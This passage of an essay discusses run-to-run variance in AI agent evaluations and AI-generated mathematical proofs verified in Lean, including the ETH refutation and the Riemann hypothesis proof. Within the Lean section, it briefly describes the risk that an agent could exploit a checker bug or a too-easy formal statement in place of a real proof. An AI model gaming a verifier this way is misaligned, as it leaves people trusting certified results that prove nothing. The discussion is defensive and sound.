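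Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because the default settings are poor. In the first problem, the best of 60 randomly chosen combinations missed by 0.635 metres. That is about 13 standard deviations better than the default, so it would easily have met the threshold too. Passing shows that the new settings improve on the default, but not that the agent searched well. Jain and Linares also ran the agent only once on each problem, and a second search might have ended with different settings. The ten seeds measure only how reliable the final settings are.

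Step 5 also showed that undoing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. In the first problem, four of the agent's nine changes made no difference when Jain and Linares undid them individually, but undoing all four together nearly doubled the error, from 0.101 to 0.192 metres.

### Zero out of fourteen

A lucky or unlucky run can suggest an improvement or a limit that does not exist. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained an agent that operates websites by looking at the screen and clicking. On a copy of a job site, the agent repeatedly failed to click the filter for remote jobs because it treated the filter as already on. In an earlier draft, they had reported 0 successes out of 14 after training the agent to correct this error, and concluded that training could not fix it.

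They then repeated the training with five seeds and tested each resulting agent on new screens where clicking the filter was the right next step. The five agents clicked it in 0%, 24%, 76%, 81% and 86% of cases. Sahu and Pandey retracted the conclusion. They also withdrew a second claim, that success rose steadily with the number of training examples, after repeated runs did not reproduce it.

Their new mean of 0.53 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.63, which is probably too narrow. They calculated it from all 105 graded screens, but those screens come from only five trained agents, and results from the same agent tend to be alike. Calculated from the five agents with the formula for small samples, the interval would run from about 0.05 to just over 1, an impossible upper limit for a success rate. Five runs are too few here, and the results do not follow a bell curve. In a set of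 ten runs, about 40% ended near 0.09 and the rest near 0.80. Sahu and Pandey give a more realistic interval of 0.19 to 0.81 for the average of the middle half of those runs.

When results from repeated runs fall into two distinct groups, the mean is a result that hardly ever occurs. Authors should list the result of every run, which takes one line for five or ten runs.

Changing only the seed would have missed much of the variation on this task, because 48% of the variance came from which batch of examples the agent had trained on and at most 10% from the training seed. Repeated evaluation of the same agent added almost no variance, unlike in XLand-MiniGrid. Since the sources of variance differ between tasks, a rule such as "use ten seeds" cannot suit every experiment.

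In another test, the same set-up solved five tasks out of five and then none out of five. Sahu and Pandey traced this to their server, which reloaded the model before each attempt. The results became stable when they loaded it only once. Few papers would mention this detail, and a reader who saw only the first five attempts would have had no reason to ask about it.

### What to do when runs are expensive

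The obvious objection to repeated runs is cost, since a team with a large budget can afford 36 runs of each system but a university group may not be able to afford three. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the training method. They calculated that confirming their largest effect would have taken about 11 seeds for each version, and a smaller one about 40, but they "could not afford either".

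Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experience also supports running at least a few repeats. The repeats overturned five conclusions they had already written down, and they regretted not running them first. The repeats also showed which results they could keep. All three versions reasoned in Greek, and the length of their reasoning varied only between 132 and 152 words. They therefore built the paper around these measures and stopped interpreting small differences in accuracy.

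Small teams can manage repeated runs if they plan for them. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent developed using 32 graphics processors, with findings still checked across several seeds. A team can repeat only the comparison in its abstract and run everything else once. When most of the noise comes from evaluation, the team can re-evaluate a saved model instead of retraining it. In XLand-MiniGrid, evaluation took about a minute, compared with five or six for training.

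Running each agent once on many tasks also gives some information about how much the difference in their scores could vary by chance. Suppose that, out of 500 problems, a new agent solves 60 that the old one fails, and the old one solves 50 that the new one fails. The new agent leads by 10 problems, or 2 percentage points. If the outcomes on different problems are independent, the standard error of that lead is about √(60 + 50)/500, or 2.1 percentage points, so the lead could easily be luck. This calculation needs no extra runs, but it misses anything that affects all the problems at once, such as the training seed or a change on the server.

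It would be unfair, and would favour rich laboratories, if conferences required a fixed number of runs. They can require authors to state the number and to limit their claims accordingly. In an invented comparison with ten runs of each agent, the authors could write:

> We ran the old and new agents ten times each on all 500 problems between 3 and 9 November, alternating between them, with the software versions and limits listed in the appendix. The new agent solved 33.0% of the problems on average and the old one 31.0%, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points for each. The difference is 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.4). We included every run and counted crashes as failures. The interval covers variation between runs on these problems, but not variation across other problems, training seeds or graders.

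With one run of each, the numbers could be the same but the claim could not:

> We ran each agent once because of the cost. The new agent solved 33.0% of the problems and the old one 31.0%. We did not measure the variation between runs. Other researchers have found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points on this benchmark, so chance could explain the difference, and we do not claim that the new agent is better.

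The borrowed standard deviations are only a rough guide, since they come from other models and other software. But if the new agent had solved 60% of the problems, they would be enough to rule out chance as the explanation.

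## The Exponential Time Hypothesis: an AI result checked by a proof assistant

A theorem needs no error bar, because anyone who correctly checks a valid proof gets the same answer, whatever random seed produced it. In October 2026, AI models at two companies separately refuted a central assumption of theoretical computer science. Both companies had the proof written in the formal language of Lean, a proof assistant program that checks every step.

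### The hypothesis and its refutation

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an assumption about a logic problem called 3-SAT. An instance is a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to determine whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is satisfied. With n variables there are 2^n possible settings, about a million for 20 variables and about 10^15 for 50.

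Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, there is a limit to how much time better algorithms can save by not trying every choice. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, defines the hypothesis as the claim that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double that minimum time. Refuting the hypothesis requires beating 2^(cn) for every positive c, however small.

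OpenAI announced on October 26 that an internal model had done so. Its algorithm takes time 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)), apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. The exponent is n times the fraction log log n/√(log n), which shrinks towards zero and so eventually falls below any fixed c. The fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and constant factors left out, it is 0.66 for n = 2^100, 0.13 for n = 2^10,000 and 0.02 for n = 2^1,000,000.

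The algorithm is therefore useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its better version tries every choice on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). That number has almost 40,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large. This doesn't weaken the theorem, which is about what happens as n grows without limit. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis and lose that support, although Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true.

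### Two accounts of who did what

Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day later on Hexagon, a site for mathematics papers. According to its provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input", and Anthropic researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The page is labeled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts".

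OpenAI put more emphasis on what people would do after the release. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to verify and study this result.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
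|---|---|---|
| The AI's part | An internal model produced the refutation | An internal model found the core algorithm |
| The human part | Outside experts study the result after release | Employees worked on the presentation with Claude |
| Material for readers | A paper and a Lean proof | A paper with its source files, reported as formalised in Lean |
| Named author | The company, according to a blog | The company |

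*ETH Is Dead* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post from an account called "hermes-bot", lists "OPENAI" as the sole author of the 67-page paper. The post is a weak source. If it is right, neither the paper's byline nor the post's names a person. A company can correct or withdraw a paper, and OpenAI set up a procedure for revisions in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* when it released hundreds of other results on October 6. But a reader with a question about one step of the argument doesn't know who, if anyone, can answer it.

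Anthropic's label about human understanding is useful because conferences and journals rarely ask for this information on their disclosure forms. The label would be more useful if it specified which parts people understand. The provenance statement also leaves out the prompt and the number of failed attempts.

Whether the hypothesis is false doesn't depend on how many attempts failed, but a claim that the model can solve problems like this needs a sample size. A second run might find a different proof or none, just as repeated runs of other agents give different scores. Two companies' models reached similar results at about the same time, which makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't show how often either model succeeds.

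### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem, and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows logically from the axioms and earlier results. Unlike an LLM judge, the kernel does not assess whether an argument is plausible, and it applies the same checks whether an AI or a person wrote the proof.

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. Researchers found several in 2026 with help from AI models that had become good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one do this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different programmers, since these are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker that comes with a formal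 proof of its own reliability.

People still have to check that the Lean statement means what the paper claims. The most detailed guide to this is Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI's October 6 release included about 290 theorems with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "with Lean proof" beside the title could easily have assumed that it did.

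### A true theorem about the wrong thing

An incorrect definition is harder to spot than a missing theorem. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here are two ways to define a prime:

- Correct: a whole number greater than 1 that *only* 1 and itself divide.
- Incorrect: a whole number greater than 1 that 1 and itself divide.

Every whole number is divisible by 1 and by itself, so under the second definition every number greater than 1 is "prime". The conjecture then takes one line to prove. For any even n greater than 2, write n = 2 + (n − 2), for example 28 = 2 + 26. Both parts are greater than 1, so both are "prime". Lean would correctly accept this proof because the statement is true under that definition, but the headline "Goldbach's conjecture, checked in Lean" would still be false.

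If a mistake in formalizing a theorem makes it false, the proof can't be completed. For example, Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem meant to say that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy doesn't block the proof, and an AI agent under pressure to finish can easily benefit from such a mistake.

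A Lean statement of a result about the Exponential Time Hypothesis can go wrong in a similar way, because it has to define what counts as one step of running time. If the definition let a program compute any function in one step, a program could solve 3-SAT in one step and the refutation would be trivial. Someone therefore has to read the definitions. Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but anyone who needs the paper's exact bound has to rely on the written proof.

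An author can introduce an extra assumption as an axiom or as a condition in the theorem's statement. Lean also temporarily treats a gap in a proof as an axiom. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones. The command would not list a condition such as P in "if P holds, then the hypothesis is false", so only someone who read the statement would notice it.

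### The Riemann hypothesis

Less than a month later, these checks had to settle whether a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known problem in mathematics, was correct. The hypothesis says that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood ones called trivial. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it working with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper with the proof in English.

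The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They confirmed four things:

1. The statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people found independently.
3. The code proves that statement. Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a file that contains only Mathlib's version.
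4. The proof is valid according to several checkers, including Lean's own kernel and Breitner's.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Claude Code. An AI checking an AI's work would be a reason for caution in most of the research described so far, but it matters much less here because anyone can run the same programs on the same files.

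The first check is particularly strong because Loeffler and Stoll published the formal statement, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), sixteen months before the proof. Nobody could have shaped it to make the proof easier, much as registering an analysis plan before collecting data keeps the plan from being fitted to the results. Alpöge's release also contains three theorems about related functions, Dirichlet L-functions, but Artificial Wasteland points out in *The Twenty Lines* that the release supplied its own statements for those. A reader who wants to use them should look for a separate review of what they say.

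### Answering for a proof nobody has read

Nobody has read all 17 million lines. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said a written version was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The certificate from the Lean and Mathlib communities congratulates Alpöge and doesn't mention Claude, so anyone who read only the certificate would have a poor idea of how the proof was produced.

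If accountability means being able to show that a result is correct, Alpöge is better placed than most authors, because he can point to checks far more thorough than any referee's. The physician in the earlier example, who could not read her agent's statistical code, had no comparable check, since no program can certify that an analysis treats missing patients sensibly.

People who care most about reliability have good reason to be satisfied with a proof assistant's check. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Authors who understand their proofs still make mistakes, and human readers miss them. Three papers in OpenAI's October 6 release have been retracted over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

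Mathematicians have also long accepted results they didn't fully understand. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs in his field and trusted the authors and other readers. Those people did understand the proofs, so a better precedent is his experience as a graduate student, described in the same post. He checked every step of an early manuscript by Johan Håstad, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". A person can verify a proof line by line, much as Lean does, and still be unable to explain it.

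In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that verification is not enough to make something a proof. They argue that a proof must be intelligible, something people can share, and a source of insight, and that the AI "proofs" have provided none of this. This definition is too strict, because it would mean that the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved even though we know it follows from the axioms. Their argument is more convincing as an account of what mathematicians want from a proof besides certainty.

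The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows why mathematicians want a proof they can understand. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof. Fortnow also reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the result leads to a faster way to simulate a class of theoretical machines. Lean could have confirmed the original theorem without anyone noticing that consequence. Neither company's authors had to supply this understanding themselves, but whoever did needed a paper that a person could read. Alpöge's release gave other mathematicians much less to start from.

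An author can therefore answer for the truth of a formally checked theorem without following the whole proof, if a person understands the statement and its definitions. Authors need their own grounds to answer for anything Lean did not check, such as an explanation of why the theorem holds, a claim that the method is new, or credit to earlier work. Without them, they should leave the claim out or say that nobody has confirmed it.

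### What mathematicians recommend

The strictest version of an author's duty comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine researchers including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes a long-standing norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Lean now lets authors verify an argument without understanding it. The group addresses its recommendations to AI companies but cannot enforce them. It also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Weeks later, both refutations came from such models.

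Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends that formal proof "supplement existing mathematical practice" and that subject experts guide the formal libraries. This is sensible, since the Riemann proof was easy to certify largely because experts had already put the right statement in Mathlib. Mathlib still lacks the definitions for many other problems. Xena mentions a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of new code. Someone would have to check all of that code before a proof of the formal statement could be accepted as a proof of the conjecture.

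These recommendations are not binding on authors. arXiv's rule on authors' responsibility is, and it makes no exception for formally checked proofs.

Universities may end up using hiring to enforce the norm that researchers understand their own work. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects that once departments use AI disclosures to judge candidates, people will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. He recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty. The group wants departments to consider at most three works per candidate from July 2026 onwards and to test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly than before, for instance in a blackboard talk.
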